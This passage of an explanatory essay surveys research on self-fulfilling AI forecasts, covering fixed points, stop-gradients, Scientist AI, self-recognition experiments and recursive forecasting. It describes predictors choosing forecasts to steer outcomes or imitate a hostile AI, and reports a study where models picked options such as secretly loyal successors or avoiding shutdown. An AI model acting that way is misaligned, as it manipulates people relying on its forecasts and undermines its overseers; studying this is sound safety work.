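Treutlein and Hudson give exact payoffs for the game between the part of a predictor that chooses its forecast and the part that revises its beliefs. The first player chooses p and receives the score S(p, q). The second chooses the belief q and loses ½(f(p) − q)². At a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can improve its payoff alone, q = f(p) and p = q, so the equilibria of this "oracle game" are exactly the fixed points of f.

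The result changes if the first player moves first and knows that the second will respond. The first player can then choose p for its effect on q, and in the bank example it would announce 93.6% or 6.4%. The omitted term measures what the first player gains by taking that response into account.

This difference also appears in *decision theory*, the study of how an agent should choose. In causal decision theory, an agent weighs only what its choice causes, while in evidential decision theory it also weighs what the choice is evidence of. In the earlier example, a company's model answers a question in October about the annual report the model will write in spring. If the company deletes the October answer, the answer cannot affect the report, but it is still evidence of how the model will write.

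An agent that follows causal decision theory treats the spring text as fixed when it chooses its October answer, just as the first player in the oracle game treats q as fixed. According to Treutlein and Hudson, the agent can stand by its choice only at an equilibrium of that game. An agent that follows evidential decision theory could choose an October answer because choosing it suggests that the spring report will be easy to predict.

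### What a stop-gradient cannot reach

A stop-gradient acts only during training, but the finished predictor reasons about its own forecast when it answers a question. It may have learned to do this on tasks where its forecast did not affect the outcome.

Suppose the training text includes an economics exercise that asks for the price p at which demand for loaves, 100 − 2p, equals supply, 3p. The answer, 20, is printed in the book. A model that learns to predict these answers may learn to solve equations like this one, and that skill could later help it find a forecast that equals the probability of the outcome once the forecast is made. The stop-gradient on bank forecasts never affected how the model learned this skill.

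The model may also have learned to compare the consequences of several possible announcements, because people do this in the text it learned from. If it uses this ability to choose 85.4% for its consequences, the average update is zero. The average update is also zero if the model reaches 85.4% by habit, or if it announces 14.6%.

A stop-gradient can still help correct inaccurate forecasts. If the model announces 93.6% to get a better score, training on the results pushes the forecast down because the true chance is 89.1%. This works only if the developers train on enough cases in which the forecast affected the outcome, and it doesn't remove the reasoning behind the inaccurate forecasts.

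Treutlein and Hudson acknowledge that a predictor trained with a stop-gradient may still steer outcomes toward a fixed point, and that it may optimize for a different objective on new questions. They still prefer a stop-gradient to training without one, but they think the safest predictors would forecast only things they cannot influence.

### Selection outside the training step

Developers can also restore the omitted term unintentionally by choosing among predictors based on how well they do after deployment. Treutlein and Hudson cite 2020 work by Krueger and colleagues on how such selection can get around a stop-gradient. One example is a *hyperparameter search*, in which developers try many training settings, such as different step sizes, and keep whichever works best. If they judge each setting by its total score on outcomes that its forecasts influenced, the search favours settings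 that produce influential, high-scoring forecasts, even if the stop-gradient works perfectly in every training run.

If developers tried different versions of a predictor on many banks like ours, a version that always announces 85.4% would have a better average logarithmic score than one that always announces 50%. After about twenty forecasts, the gap would be twice its standard error, which is enough to distinguish it from chance fairly well. Even a short trial could therefore favour one fixed point over another. A version that announces the exaggerated forecast of 93.6% would score better still, but it would take more than 1,300 forecasts to distinguish it as clearly from the 85.4% version.

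Some learning methods directly account for a forecast's effect on the outcome. With *policy gradients*, common in reinforcement learning, the predictor tries different forecasts and training makes the ones that scored well more likely. Developers could also train a system to estimate the score of each possible forecast and announce the one with the highest estimate. According to Treutlein and Hudson, both methods optimize the score a forecast gets after publication, and the forecast with the best score is usually inaccurate.

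Oesterheld and colleagues simulated how large the resulting errors might be on questions with five possible outcomes. They generated random linear response functions and found the forecast with the best quadratic score for 948 of them. The average distance between this forecast and the probabilities it brought about was 0.10, about the same as overstating one outcome's probability by seven percentage points and understating another's by seven. In a quarter of cases, the distance was more than 0.138. These were toy problems, but they suggest that the omitted term can make a forecast noticeably less accurate.

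How developers measure success can cause the same problem. *Regret* is how much better a predictor could have scored. Treutlein and Hudson compare the predictor with a rival that is scored on the outcomes the predictor's forecasts produced. By this measure, all three of the bank's fixed points have zero average regret. Under another definition, the rival is scored on the outcomes its own forecasts would produce. Announcing 14.6% then scores about 0.057 per forecast below the best possible, and a developer who tries to close that gap will push the predictor towards exaggeration.

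### Could developers supply the missing examples?

Developers could try to fix this by training the predictor on questions about its own influence, with the correct answers as labels, but someone would have to choose the label when several answers are correct. For the bank, 14.6%, 50% and 85.4% are all correct, and if developers always use 14.6% as the label, they have made the choice themselves.

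Even then, the predictor may learn a different rule from the one its trainers intended. Suppose they write a thousand questions about bank runs, shortages and other bad events, and always label them with the lowest self-consistent probability. "Choose the lowest number" and "choose the best outcome for people" both fit every label. If a customer then asks for the chance that the bank will stay open, the first rule gives 14.6% and the second gives 85.4%. Adding questions about the chance of good events would separate these two rules, but other rules, such as "choose the best outcome for banks", could still fit.

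Developers can avoid choosing a label by asking what would happen if a particular forecast were published. For example, if the newspaper publishes 30%, the chance of a run is 27.3%. This question has one right answer, but that answer doesn't determine which forecast the predictor should publish.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, propose training of this kind. They want the predictor to treat a published forecast as an intervention, as if somebody had set the figure from outside. Normally, a warning of 85.4% might suggest that the newspaper had bad news about the bank's reserves, but a figure set from outside reveals nothing about them and can affect only what happens next. To teach the predictor about such effects, they suggest setting up small situations in which forecasts influence outcomes and adding the results to the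 training data.

A separate program, called the scaffold, then selects the forecast to publish. It could query the predictor for the outcome that would follow from each possible figure, find the bank's three self-consistent forecasts, and choose one by an explicit rule. If no forecast is self-consistent, the scaffold can publish the one with the smallest mismatch. Somebody still has to write the rule, but a regulator could read it much more easily than a habit encoded in a network's parameters.

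### Training without a stake in the outcome

The predictor in this proposal is part of a design called Scientist AI. Bengio and colleagues want the predictor to approximate a *Bayesian posterior*, the probabilities that follow from combining initial assumptions with a fixed set of evidence. They call the training *consequence-invariant* because nothing in it may favour a predictor for the effects of its published answers. This rule applies to choosing between saved versions of the predictor as well as to updating it, so it also rules out the trials on real banks described above. Lu and Bengio (2026) make the same point in *AI Safety*, writing that the predictor can forecast how an action would change the world, but that causing the change does not improve its training score.

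Bengio and colleagues also suggest using a stop-gradient in a different way, between two parts of training. The first part would learn explanations from the fixed records, and the second would use those explanations to predict the future. The stop-gradient would keep errors in the second part from changing the explanations, so a predictor could not revise its account of why past banks failed just to make its forecasts about future banks fit together better. Bengio and colleagues have not yet worked out whether this construction meets their formal definition of consequence-invariance.

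That definition relies on symmetry. If two futures are equally likely under the initial assumptions and swapping them would not change the past, training must treat them alike. Their example is a marker that moves one step left or right at a time. If the predictor announces a chance between 25% and 75% that the next step is to the right, that becomes the true chance, so every forecast in that range is self-consistent. A predictor could steer the marker to +5 by announcing 75% whenever the marker was left of +5 and 25% whenever it was right of +5.

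The symmetry rules this out for a predictor that fully satisfies it. Its forecasts at positions +3 and −3, for example, must add up to 100%, but the steering rule would give 75% at both. The predictor could still steer the marker to zero by announcing 75% at −3 and 25% at +3. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that symmetry removes only some ways of choosing among self-consistent forecasts. They also require symmetry only of the training process, since a partly trained predictor will make uneven errors, and they say symmetry would be hard to check from a system's answers alone.

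They then consider which predictor developers are likely to get when many have the same training loss. They put an upper limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous one. To calculate it, they group predictors by loss, then multiply the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training by the largest factor by which training could increase it. If at most one in a billion predictors in any group were dangerous and training could multiply that share by at most a thousand, the chance would be at most one in a million.

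Those figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. Bengio and colleagues argue that both numbers should be small, because causing serious harm would take many coordinated errors and training would not directly favour them. This is a more plausible defence against a long hidden plan than against one bad choice between fixed points. A forecast of 85.4% for the bank would be correct once published, so it needs no coordinated errors. Their design relies on the scaffold to prevent that choice.

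So far the design consists of requirements and arguments, without a complete training method or tests of a finished system. It allows developers to add the results of published forecasts to the data for a later predictor. If each record includes the figure that the newspaper published, the next predictor can learn how depositors react to it. If the figure is missing, the records will show only that runs happened in about 14.6% of cases. The next predictor could then learn that rate as a fact about banks, even though it resulted from the first scaffold's choice.

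## When does a predictor end up predicting what an AI would say?

A published forecast can change the bank records that a later predictor learns from. AI systems also write a growing share of the text that language models learn to continue, which creates a problem even for a model whose forecasts nobody has acted on. To predict how a text continues, a model has to infer roughly who is writing it. If the evidence suggests that the model itself is the writer, it is predicting its own next words.

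Take the company that drafts its annual reports with a language model. In October, someone asks that model how likely next spring's report is to describe the outlook as "strong". The accounts settle whether the company made a profit, but the choice of adjective is up to whoever drafts the report. The question can lose its answer in four steps:

1. The model looks at past reports, which people wrote, and estimates a 70% chance.
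2. It sees signs that an AI will draft this report, such as the date or a company announcement.
3. It infers that the AI is itself, so the question is now how likely it is to write "strong".
4. It has no settled habit to go by. When it drafts the report, it will write "strong" as often as it thinks such a report would, so any figure it gives in October is correct.

Hubinger and colleagues point out that once a model treats the output it is predicting as its own, essentially any output is a valid prediction, and it is very hard to guarantee anything about what the model will do. This is the case f(p) = p, as with the fair organiser's wheel.

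A model that is only fairly sure of the author is in a better position. Let w be the chance that it will draft the report itself, and suppose that otherwise a person will. Then

f(p) = 0.7(1 − w) + wp.

As long as w is below 1, the only self-consistent answer is still 70%, but the pull towards it weakens as w rises. If w is 0.9 and the model answers 90%, the true chance is 88%, so the answer is only two points off the true chance even though it is 20 points above the self-consistent answer.

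When w is high, small habits in the model's drafting change the self-consistent answer a lot. If w is 0.9 and the model writes "strong" two percentage points more often than it forecasts, the self-consistent answer moves from 70% to 88%.

### Reading its own words

A language model normally generates each word from all the text so far, including its own output, so by the end of a long answer, most of its input is text it wrote. Hubinger and colleagues think this makes a model especially likely to infer that it is the author. It can infer this without being told, because its own authorship may be the most likely explanation for the text.

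The model will draw that inference only if it is better at recognising its own text than at producing realistic text. If it can't tell its output from real text, even a page of its own writing is no evidence of who wrote it. Otherwise, the evidence accumulates as it writes. Suppose the model starts out 99% sure that a person is writing, and each sentence it produces is 1.2 times as likely if the model is the author as if a person is. It should then put the chance that it is the author at 28% after 20 sentences and 94% after 40.

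Hubinger and colleagues expect recognising generated text to be easier than writing text that passes as genuine, because some things are easier to check than to produce. Their example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes nobody has found. Anyone with a computer can check a proposed pair of factors by multiplying them. A model that writes a news story announcing the factors will almost certainly get them wrong, and if it then checks them, it can detect that the story is not genuine. Hubinger and colleagues grant that for some problems, producing an answer may be easier than checking it. Most prose contains nothing like a prime factorisation, but an invented court case or a column of figures with the wrong total could also reveal that a model wrote the text.

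The clues become stronger when people start a model's next task from its earlier output. If researchers ask a model to predict a year of work on some problem, then paste the result into a new request, that request contains a year's worth of research that appeared overnight. Hubinger and colleagues think the model would eventually infer, correctly, that a predictive model had written the research.

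### Do models recognise their own text?

Experiments have given conflicting answers, partly because they measure different things. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) looked for signs that models recognize their own writing by examining their predictions instead of asking them. They measured *entropy*, which is low when a model puts most of its probability on a few possible next words and high when it spreads the probability over many. They took five models that developers had trained to act as assistants, and had each one read its own replies and those of the other four to the same 20 prompts.

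Every model's next-word predictions had the lowest entropy on its own replies. The gap between entropy on a model's own replies and on other models' text was near zero at about two billion parameters and largest at about 70 billion. At the larger size, the extra entropy on another model's text was roughly equivalent to having 10% to 50% more equally likely next words to choose from.

G. and Lindsey also tested saved versions of the model OLMo-3 from successive stages of its training. The *base model*, which had only learned to predict text, showed essentially no gap. After training on example conversations, the model showed the gap, but only for text in the assistant's part of a conversation. After further training on pairs of better and worse replies, it showed the gap wherever the text was placed.

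This is mildly reassuring about pure predictors, since a base model is the closest thing to one, and this one showed no sign of distinguishing its own text from that of other AI systems. But a base model that doesn't make that distinction could still distinguish AI text from human text.

We would also expect the lower entropy from a system that predicts its own words, because confident forecasts score best when any forecast would come true. G. and Lindsey similarly suggest that a model that is acting might benefit from more predictable outputs. But the two training stages that produced the effect in OLMo-3 did not use text the model was writing at the time, so they could not have rewarded it for predicting itself. G. and Lindsey leave the mechanism open.

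Asking a model directly whether it wrote something gives less clear results. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, G. (2026) gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an assistant model from Meta, several kinds of one-sentence news summaries, about 30 of each. The model put the probability that it had written a summary at 85% to 88% for its own and close to zero for human ones. But it was similarly confident that it had written summaries by a base model, which G. interprets as the model recognising text that it could have produced.

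The model also failed to identify some of its own work. It identified summaries as its own with a probability of 89% if it had written them while playing a librarian, but only 5% if it had written them while playing a pirate. It seems to recognise the assistant's voice, whichever system produced the words. That is enough for the collapse to occur, because the model in the annual-report example only has to infer that the drafter is a system that writes as it does.

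*Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) found much less recognition. Ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, each wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words. Each model then judged whether it had written each text in the full set. On average, the models were right about 82.1% of the shorter texts and 72.3% of the longer ones, whereas always answering "no" would have been right 90% of the time.

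When the ten models had to pick a text's author from a list of all ten, they were right about one time in ten, the rate expected by chance. On the longer texts, only four ever named themselves, and 97.7% of all guesses went to OpenAI's GPT models or Anthropic's Claude, which had written 40% of the texts. Although the models could generally identify their own family, they credited their own writing to other companies' models, often reasoning that good text must come from a leading one.

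A model's denial is weak evidence that it hasn't recognised its own text. GPT-5 leaned towards "no" on the grounds that claiming authorship without certainty "isn't a good idea", an answer that could come from manners learned in training. G. and Lindsey found that the processes behind a model's explicit reports differ from those that lower its entropy. When they inserted the opening words of a reply for a model, it could often report this, but its report didn't depend on the internal signals that tracked how surprising the text was.

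Other evidence suggests that a model's judgment about whether it wrote a text is easy to change. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which models asked to identify their own answer chose the one they judged best. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) describes another in which researchers found a pattern of activity inside a small Llama model and could adjust it to make the model treat any given text as its own writing or not.

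The safest reading is that assistant models from 2024 and 2025 could often detect text in their own style but were poor at identifying which system wrote it. None of these experiments included the strongest models of 2026.

A forecast can come true even if the predictor is wrong about who will write the text. Suppose the model that answers in October assumes that a GPT model will draft the report, and predicts GPT's wording. In spring, the same model drafts the report, still assumes the text is GPT's, and writes what it expects GPT to write. The October forecast comes true although it named the wrong author, much as the predictor in the metal box confirmed its theory about paperclips.

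### When any AI might be the author

The author may also be an AI unlike the predictor. The question then has an answer, but the answer is what another AI would write. Hubinger and colleagues consider this a worse problem than a model predicting itself, and they opened their discussion of it with an example from GPT-3.5, a 2022 OpenAI model.

The model generated a short, bland article about automation and jobs under the title "The future of AI". Hubinger and colleagues then prompted it to complete "This article was written by", and it produced "an AI writer". They took this to mean that by the end of the article, the model assigned a higher probability to an AI author than to a human one.

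They noted several caveats. OpenAI had trained this model further on human feedback, which might have taught it to describe itself as an AI. When they put the question about the author before the article rather than after, the model answered "Sophia". The change might mean that the model had recognised the style of its own article, or only that AI-written pages typically name the author at the end. Sophia is also the name of a well-known robot, so even that answer is ambiguous. They could reproduce the article on the same day but not later, because something about the model had changed. The example shows that a model could make the inference, but gives very little evidence of how often models did.

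The argument behind the example has held up better, because it relies only on ordinary reasoning from evidence. A predictor should consider an AI author more likely when AIs write a larger share of text of the same date and kind. In 2022, AI-written text was still mostly a future possibility. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* that by August 2026, about 24% of pages in Common Crawl, a public web archive that developers use for training data, contained text that an AI had written or edited. The share has grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year over the previous two years.

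Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) sampled the same archive for *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, but put the figure at only 10% of English-language pages in July 2026. They counted the pages that a single detector flagged, while Visokay and colleagues combined two detectors and corrected for the detectors' errors. Sampling only English pages can't explain the lower figure, because Visokay and colleagues found more AI text in English than in other languages. Developers filter web pages before training on them, so neither figure is the share of AI text in any particular model's training data.

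For a predictor, a text's date matters more than the overall share of AI writing. Text from 2019 almost certainly had a human author. Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI writing in more than a third of pages published since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform* reports that another team classed about 35% of newly published websites in mid-2025 as at least partly AI-generated. A model asked to continue a page from next spring should therefore treat an AI author as a serious possibility based on the date alone.

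High quality can further raise the probability that a text came from an AI. Hubinger and colleagues compare an exceptionally strong game of chess in 1990, which must have come from great human players, with one in 2022, which almost certainly came from a machine. The same reasoning applies to any kind of prose that AIs write better than most people. Suppose AIs write one report in three, and a certain kind of polished summary is four times as common in their reports as in human ones. A predictor that reads such a summary should raise the chance of an AI author from 33% to 67%. The models that Bai and colleagues tested already reasoned this way when choosing between AI systems. They took good writing as a sign of GPT or Claude, but they were usually wrong.

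A predictor should change its forecast of a text when it learns that the author is an AI. In the study that The Decoder describes, AI-generated pages scored 107% higher than human ones on a measure of positive sentiment. If that holds for annual reports, the predictor should raise its estimate that a report will call the outlook "strong", whatever the state of the business.

Hubinger and colleagues worry most about requests for work beyond what people could plausibly do. Suppose someone asks a predictor to continue a document that solves a famously hard problem and bears next year's date. To use invented numbers, the predictor might assign a probability of one in a million to people finding the solution by then, and one in ten thousand to a hostile and very capable AI already existing and publishing a fake. The hostile AI is then a hundred times more likely to be the author, so a faithful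 predictor writes what it predicts that AI would write. The predictor could do harm this way without being very capable itself. They compare it to a human researcher who is doing her best to imitate such an AI and whose advice nobody should trust.

People making more ordinary requests may not realise that the predictor is predicting what an AI would write. An investor who asks for the likely text of a research report probably wants to know what competent analysts will conclude. If the predictor instead predicts a report written by an AI, she gets an estimate of what that AI tends to write, in the same format and the same authoritative tone.

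### Where expectations about AIs come from

A predictor that thinks an AI is the author needs some idea of how AIs behave, and it gets much of this from what people have written about them. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested how far such text shapes a model's own conduct, in a study for ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. They compared four language models of 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words):

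- one on ordinary web text;
- one on the same kind of text after a filter had removed most discussion of AI;
- one on ordinary text plus invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs behave badly;
- one on ordinary text plus a similar amount in which AIs face the same temptations and behave well.

The invented documents included news stories, research papers and science fiction. To measure their effect, Tice and colleagues told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 short scenarios with two possible actions. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. The bad option always offered some advantage, such as more resources or avoiding shutdown. The invented documents covered situations like those in 2,671 scenarios. Tice and colleagues used the other 1,503, which had no matching documents,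 to test whether any effect would spread to other situations.

| Training text | Bad option chosen, scenarios with matching documents | Bad option chosen, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

At this stage, the models had learned only to predict text. Their choices were predictions of what an AI assistant would do, as Tice and colleagues intended. When a model plays the assistant, its prediction is also the assistant's action. This would otherwise have left the model with no set answer to predict, but the training text supplied one.

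The evidence is much stronger for good examples than for bad ones. A model that picked at random would choose the bad option half the time, so 45% and 51% are both close to chance. Adding stories of badly behaved AIs made no difference on the scenarios without matching documents, while stories of well-behaved AIs had a large effect on both sets of scenarios. However, the filtered model's results suggest that ordinary writing about AI makes a model expect somewhat worse behaviour.

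Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same further training as assistants. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had read about well-behaved AIs chose the bad option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The model that had read about badly behaved AIs also did better than the one trained on ordinary text, which doesn't fit well with the simple idea that models become like the AIs they read about. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target.

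The timing of the good examples made a fairly small difference. Adding them only in the last 1% of initial training produced an assistant that chose badly 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% when they appeared throughout. Both approaches lowered the models' average scores on seven tests of general ability by two to four percentage points.

These are small models by current standards, and Tice and colleagues trained only one of each kind. A model's choice between two written options is also weak evidence of what it would do over a long task with real tools. Their further training left out several methods that leading developers use. The "self-fulfilling" in their subtitle refers to a single pass, from text about AIs to an AI's behaviour. They did not publish the models' output and train new models on it, so the study can't show whether good or bad expectations would grow over repeated rounds.

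### Would developers have to fix this anyway?

A model that could write anything and count it as correct would be useless for almost every purpose. Hubinger and colleagues therefore expect that developers will, for commercial reasons, solve the problem of models predicting themselves, whether or not they care about safety. They doubt that developers can hide from a capable model which text is its own, because details such as wrong prime factors would give it away. They are more hopeful about teaching the model to treat the text as though it had appeared on the internet and predict the most likely continuation, rather than reason that it wrote the text and so the continuation is whatever it says next.

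Today's assistants write long, coherent documents while rereading their own words, so developers have evidently avoided the crudest form of the failure. But a model that has learned to set aside its own authorship can make forecasting mistakes as a result. An AI will draft the spring report, but the model may predict what a person would write and put the chance that the report calls the outlook "strong" at 70%, when the actual chance is 90%.

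Customers would put little pressure on a developer to correct this. A customer can judge a drafted report at once, but has to wait months to check a forecast of one, and the check is uninformative if whoever wrote the report copied the forecast. Hubinger and colleagues limit their reply to the narrow case. They see no natural commercial reason for developers to stop models from predicting AIs in general, or from modelling the effects of their own predictions.

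### Does the assistant's character settle the answer?

The collapse also assumed that the model has no settled habits when it drafts. That may be roughly true of a base model, which can imitate almost any writer, but assistants have fairly definite habits. G. and Lindsey gave a base model and its assistant version eight open-ended requests, such as to think of a food and explain why it is interesting, and ran each request 50 times. For every request, the assistant chose its favourite topic far more often than the base model did. The assistant's answer to a question about what it would write about could therefore be right or wrong.

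Habits like these flatten the response function. If the assistant calls the outlook "strong" in 95% of the reports it drafts, and has no access to its October output, the correct forecast is 95%, not 70%. Whether models can forecast their own habits accurately is a separate question that other experiments have tested directly.

This seems to be the better of the two replies, since it restores a right answer instead of teaching the model to ignore the question. It may help less when a company tells the assistant to write as the chief executive, because the assistant's habits are strongest when it writes as itself. If the drafter can read the October forecast, a cooperative character may make matters worse by following it.

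Character is also a poor guide when several answers are correct. For the bank with three self-consistent forecasts, an honest and careful assistant could announce 14.6% to avoid causing a panic, or 85.4% to avoid being caught underplaying a danger. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, about 1% of the training text was enough to change how a model predicted a good assistant would act. A similar amount might shift the model's forecast towards the reassuring or the alarming figure, even if the people who assembled the text never thought about banks.

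The company may also replace its model before spring. The October model would then have to predict a successor whose behavior depends partly on its training text, some of which today's models are writing.

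## What do experiments with language models show?

An assistant that calls the outlook "strong" in 95% of the annual reports it drafts must know this about itself to correctly forecast how it will describe the outlook in the next one. Researchers have repeatedly tested this kind of self-knowledge, with mixed results. They have done much less work on how well models forecast their own later forecasts, and very little on which fixed point a model would announce.

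### Can a model predict what it will say?

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked language models to predict answers they had not yet given. In one task, they showed a model a number series, such as 1, 4, 6, and asked whether the model would continue it with an even or odd number. The model had to predict immediately, without writing out any reasoning. The researchers then gave the same model the series in a separate conversation and compared its answer with the prediction.

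At first the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer to each type of question. Binder and colleagues then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and tested it on data sets they had held back. GPT-4o's average accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

A trained model can apparently use something about itself that another model can't learn from the same examples. GPT-4o, trained on examples of Llama 70B's behaviour, was 17 percentage points less accurate at predicting Llama than Llama was at predicting itself, although GPT-4o is the more capable model. When researchers changed a model's behaviour with further training, its predictions shifted to match, even though nothing in that training described the new behaviour.

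The ability was narrow. Even after training, GPT-4o could not beat the simple guess when predicting the third word of its own answer. Models also did badly when the answer was long, such as a story, and their training did not carry over to tasks that required coordinating with copies of themselves. These cases matter most for the annual report, because it is long and because a model that must guess in October which adjective it will choose in spring is in effect trying to coordinate with a copy of itself.

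In the same year, Laine and colleagues published the Situational Awareness Dataset, a broader set of questions that test models on facts about themselves and their circumstances. Such questions can be easier than they look, because answering them may not require access to how the model behaves. Binder and colleagues point out that a model may give its own name correctly just because the name appears in its training data or instructions.

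A forecast about annual reports also concerns a rate, which is how often the model does something over many occasions. Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested rates directly in *Strangers to Themselves*. They measured the behaviour of nine models on nine sets of tests, running three of the models both with and without written reasoning. One set measured, for each academic subject, how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. They then compared the measured rates with several kinds of prediction. In the table, a correlation of 1 means that the predictions rose and fell exactly in line with the behaviour, and 0 means that they were no guide to it.

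| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model on itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model on itself, given its record in other situations | 0.19 |
| A different model, given the same record | 0.28 |
| The model on itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model on "capable AI agents in general", given the exact questions | 0.28 |
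| Other models' answers about themselves, given the exact questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

Models predicted their own behaviour no better when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general. They did have distinctive habits they could have reported, especially in tests where they acted as agents under a company's rules. The three strongest models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, showed no clear advantage in self-knowledge, though the comparison was too imprecise to rule out a small one. Asking about "you" mainly made the answers more flattering. For harmful behaviours, models working from a description estimated their own rate about 15 percentage points lower than the rate for AI agents in general.

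These results can both be right. Binder and colleagues trained models to predict a feature of one short answer, while Blandfort and Pawar mostly asked for a rate from models that had not been trained to predict it. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that training can teach a model to report an answer's features because the computation that produces the answer already contains them, whereas no single computation contains a rate over hundreds of situations. They did not test this explanation, but it fits both sets of results.

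They also trained four models on records of their own measured behaviour, and found what they call a fixed-point problem. The training improved some predictions but also changed the behaviour, so the predictions partly described how the models used to behave. As an invented example, suppose a model gives in to objections 40% of the time, and training it to report "40%" lowers the rate to 30%. The developers could measure again and train it to report "30%", but that might change the rate again. The report is accurate only if training the model to give a certain figure leaves its behaviour at that figure. Repeatedly retraining a bank forecaster on the results of its published forecasts raises the same problem, except that here the training itself changes the outcome, even if nobody reads the forecast.

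A model may also be unable to predict what its own forecast will depend on. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) had models forecast 59 college basketball games, nine times each. They defined a crux as a factual question on which a model's separate forecasts disagree and whose answer could have changed the conclusion. Before seeing any forecasts, the same model read all the scouting reports the forecasts would draw on and tried to predict the cruxes. For one game, it predicted that the crux would be whether free throws were decisive, but the forecasts disagreed on questions such as whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game.

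The predicted cruxes matched the real ones less often than they would have if the researchers had pooled the two lists and split them at random. The models also failed on 15 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, but there one model was predicting another's disagreements without the other's search results. The basketball games are therefore better evidence about self-knowledge, though they concern the reasons behind a forecast, not the forecast itself. A model might be able to predict that its forecast will be near 60% without being able to predict which facts will lead to that number.

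### Forecasting one's own later forecast

A training scheme could make a model's later forecast the thing it has to predict. Arun, in *Recursive forecasting*, a proposal on the blog of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, starts from a model that developers scored against real results only on forecasts that came due within about a month. For longer forecasts, a separate grading model judged the answer at once. Asked in August about an election in November, the forecaster may therefore write whatever would impress a grader in August. Arun would replace the three-month question with a chain of shorter ones:

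1. On 7 August, the model predicts what it will say on 7 September when asked to predict its October forecast.
2. On 7 September, it predicts its October forecast. The developers score the August answer against this one.
3. On 7 October, it forecasts the election, and they score the September answer.
4. On 7 November, they score the October forecast against the result.

The argument that honest forecasting is the best policy works backwards from the election. In October the model is scored on the result, so it should give its true probability. In September it is scored on its October forecast, so it should predict that figure. Suppose it assigns equal probability to an October figure of 40% and one of 80%, depending on the polls. Under the quadratic penalty its best answer is the average, 60%, which is also its own probability in September that the candidate will win. The same reasoning applies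 in August. If the model could predict a mistake in its later forecast, the later model, if equally able, could detect the mistake too and improve its expected score by correcting it.

Some errors enter this chain only once. If the model is bad at forecasting elections, its October forecast will be poor, and its earlier answers will predict that poor forecast. But a bias that every step shares can accumulate. Suppose the model tends to give optimistic answers and predicts that its later answers will be optimistic too. In September it predicts an October figure that is already too high, and the same bias then raises its answer further.

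How fast the error grows depends on the scoring rule. Arun considers a model that maximizes its expected score plus a bonus proportional to the probability it announces. Under the quadratic penalty, the bonus adds the same number of points at each step. Under the logarithmic score, a step from an expected figure q to an announced figure p satisfies

p = q + bp(1 − p),

where b is the size of the bonus. When p is small, this multiplies the figure by about 1/(1 − b). For an event with a true chance of 1%, a bonus chosen to add one point per step under the quadratic penalty gives 2%, 3% and 4%. Under the logarithmic score with b = 0.5, the same three steps give 2.0%, 3.8% and 7.1%.

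Arun expects training to correct such a bias quickly, because each step produces an error that the developers can penalize. This seems right for the early steps, where they can compare one figure with the next. The last step is harder to check, because an election only has a winner and a loser. If the true chance were 1%, it would take about 400 similar questions for a forecast of 2% to look wrong by twice the standard error.

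Without the comparison with the real result, as Arun notes, the model could give arbitrary answers so long as each matched the next, much as any forecast gives the right odds when the fair organiser weights the wheel to match it. A milder version of this problem could arise if the October model sees the September answer and is influenced by it. Let h be the October forecast it would give on the evidence alone, and suppose it instead gives (1 − w)h + wp, where p is the September answer. The mismatch is then (1 − w)(p − h). The honest September answer is still best, but if w is 0.9, a ten-point error produces a one-point mismatch, and the quadratic penalty is a hundredth as large.

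If people act on the forecasts, scoring them against the real outcome doesn't help choose between fixed points. For the bank with three fixed points, a chain that ends at 85.4% would score as well on average as one that ends at 14.6%. Arun accepts that the method can reward self-fulfilling forecasts. In Arun's example, several AI companies ask the system whether their rivals will stay cautious. It predicts that most will speed up, so each company speeds up to avoid falling behind.

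Arun's proposal contains no experiments, but others have tested a property that its argument depends on. Each forecast in the chain should equal the average of the forecasts that may replace it, so nobody should be able to predict from the current forecast whether the next will be higher or lower. Statisticians call this the *martingale property*. *Martingale Score* (2025) uses it to test whether a model's starting opinion predicts if reasoning will raise or lower its confidence. According to *From Drift to Coherence* (2026), Falck and colleagues showed in 2024 that modern language models violate the property in controlled experiments with simple artificial data.

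These tests follow a model as it reasons or receives more data within a single session, so they can't show how its forecasts would change over a month of news. A model whose forecasts drift predictably might also be able to predict that drift. If its forecast tends to rise from 60% to 65% after reasoning, then 65% is the correct prediction of its later forecast, even if 60% is the better forecast of the event. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) includes a task that gives a model an ethical dilemma and asks for the probabilities it will assign to two actions after reasoning step by step. To separate the two kinds of prediction, researchers could replace the dilemma with an election and compare the model's immediate forecast, its prediction of its later forecast, and the later forecast itself.

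### Forecasters in a market they move

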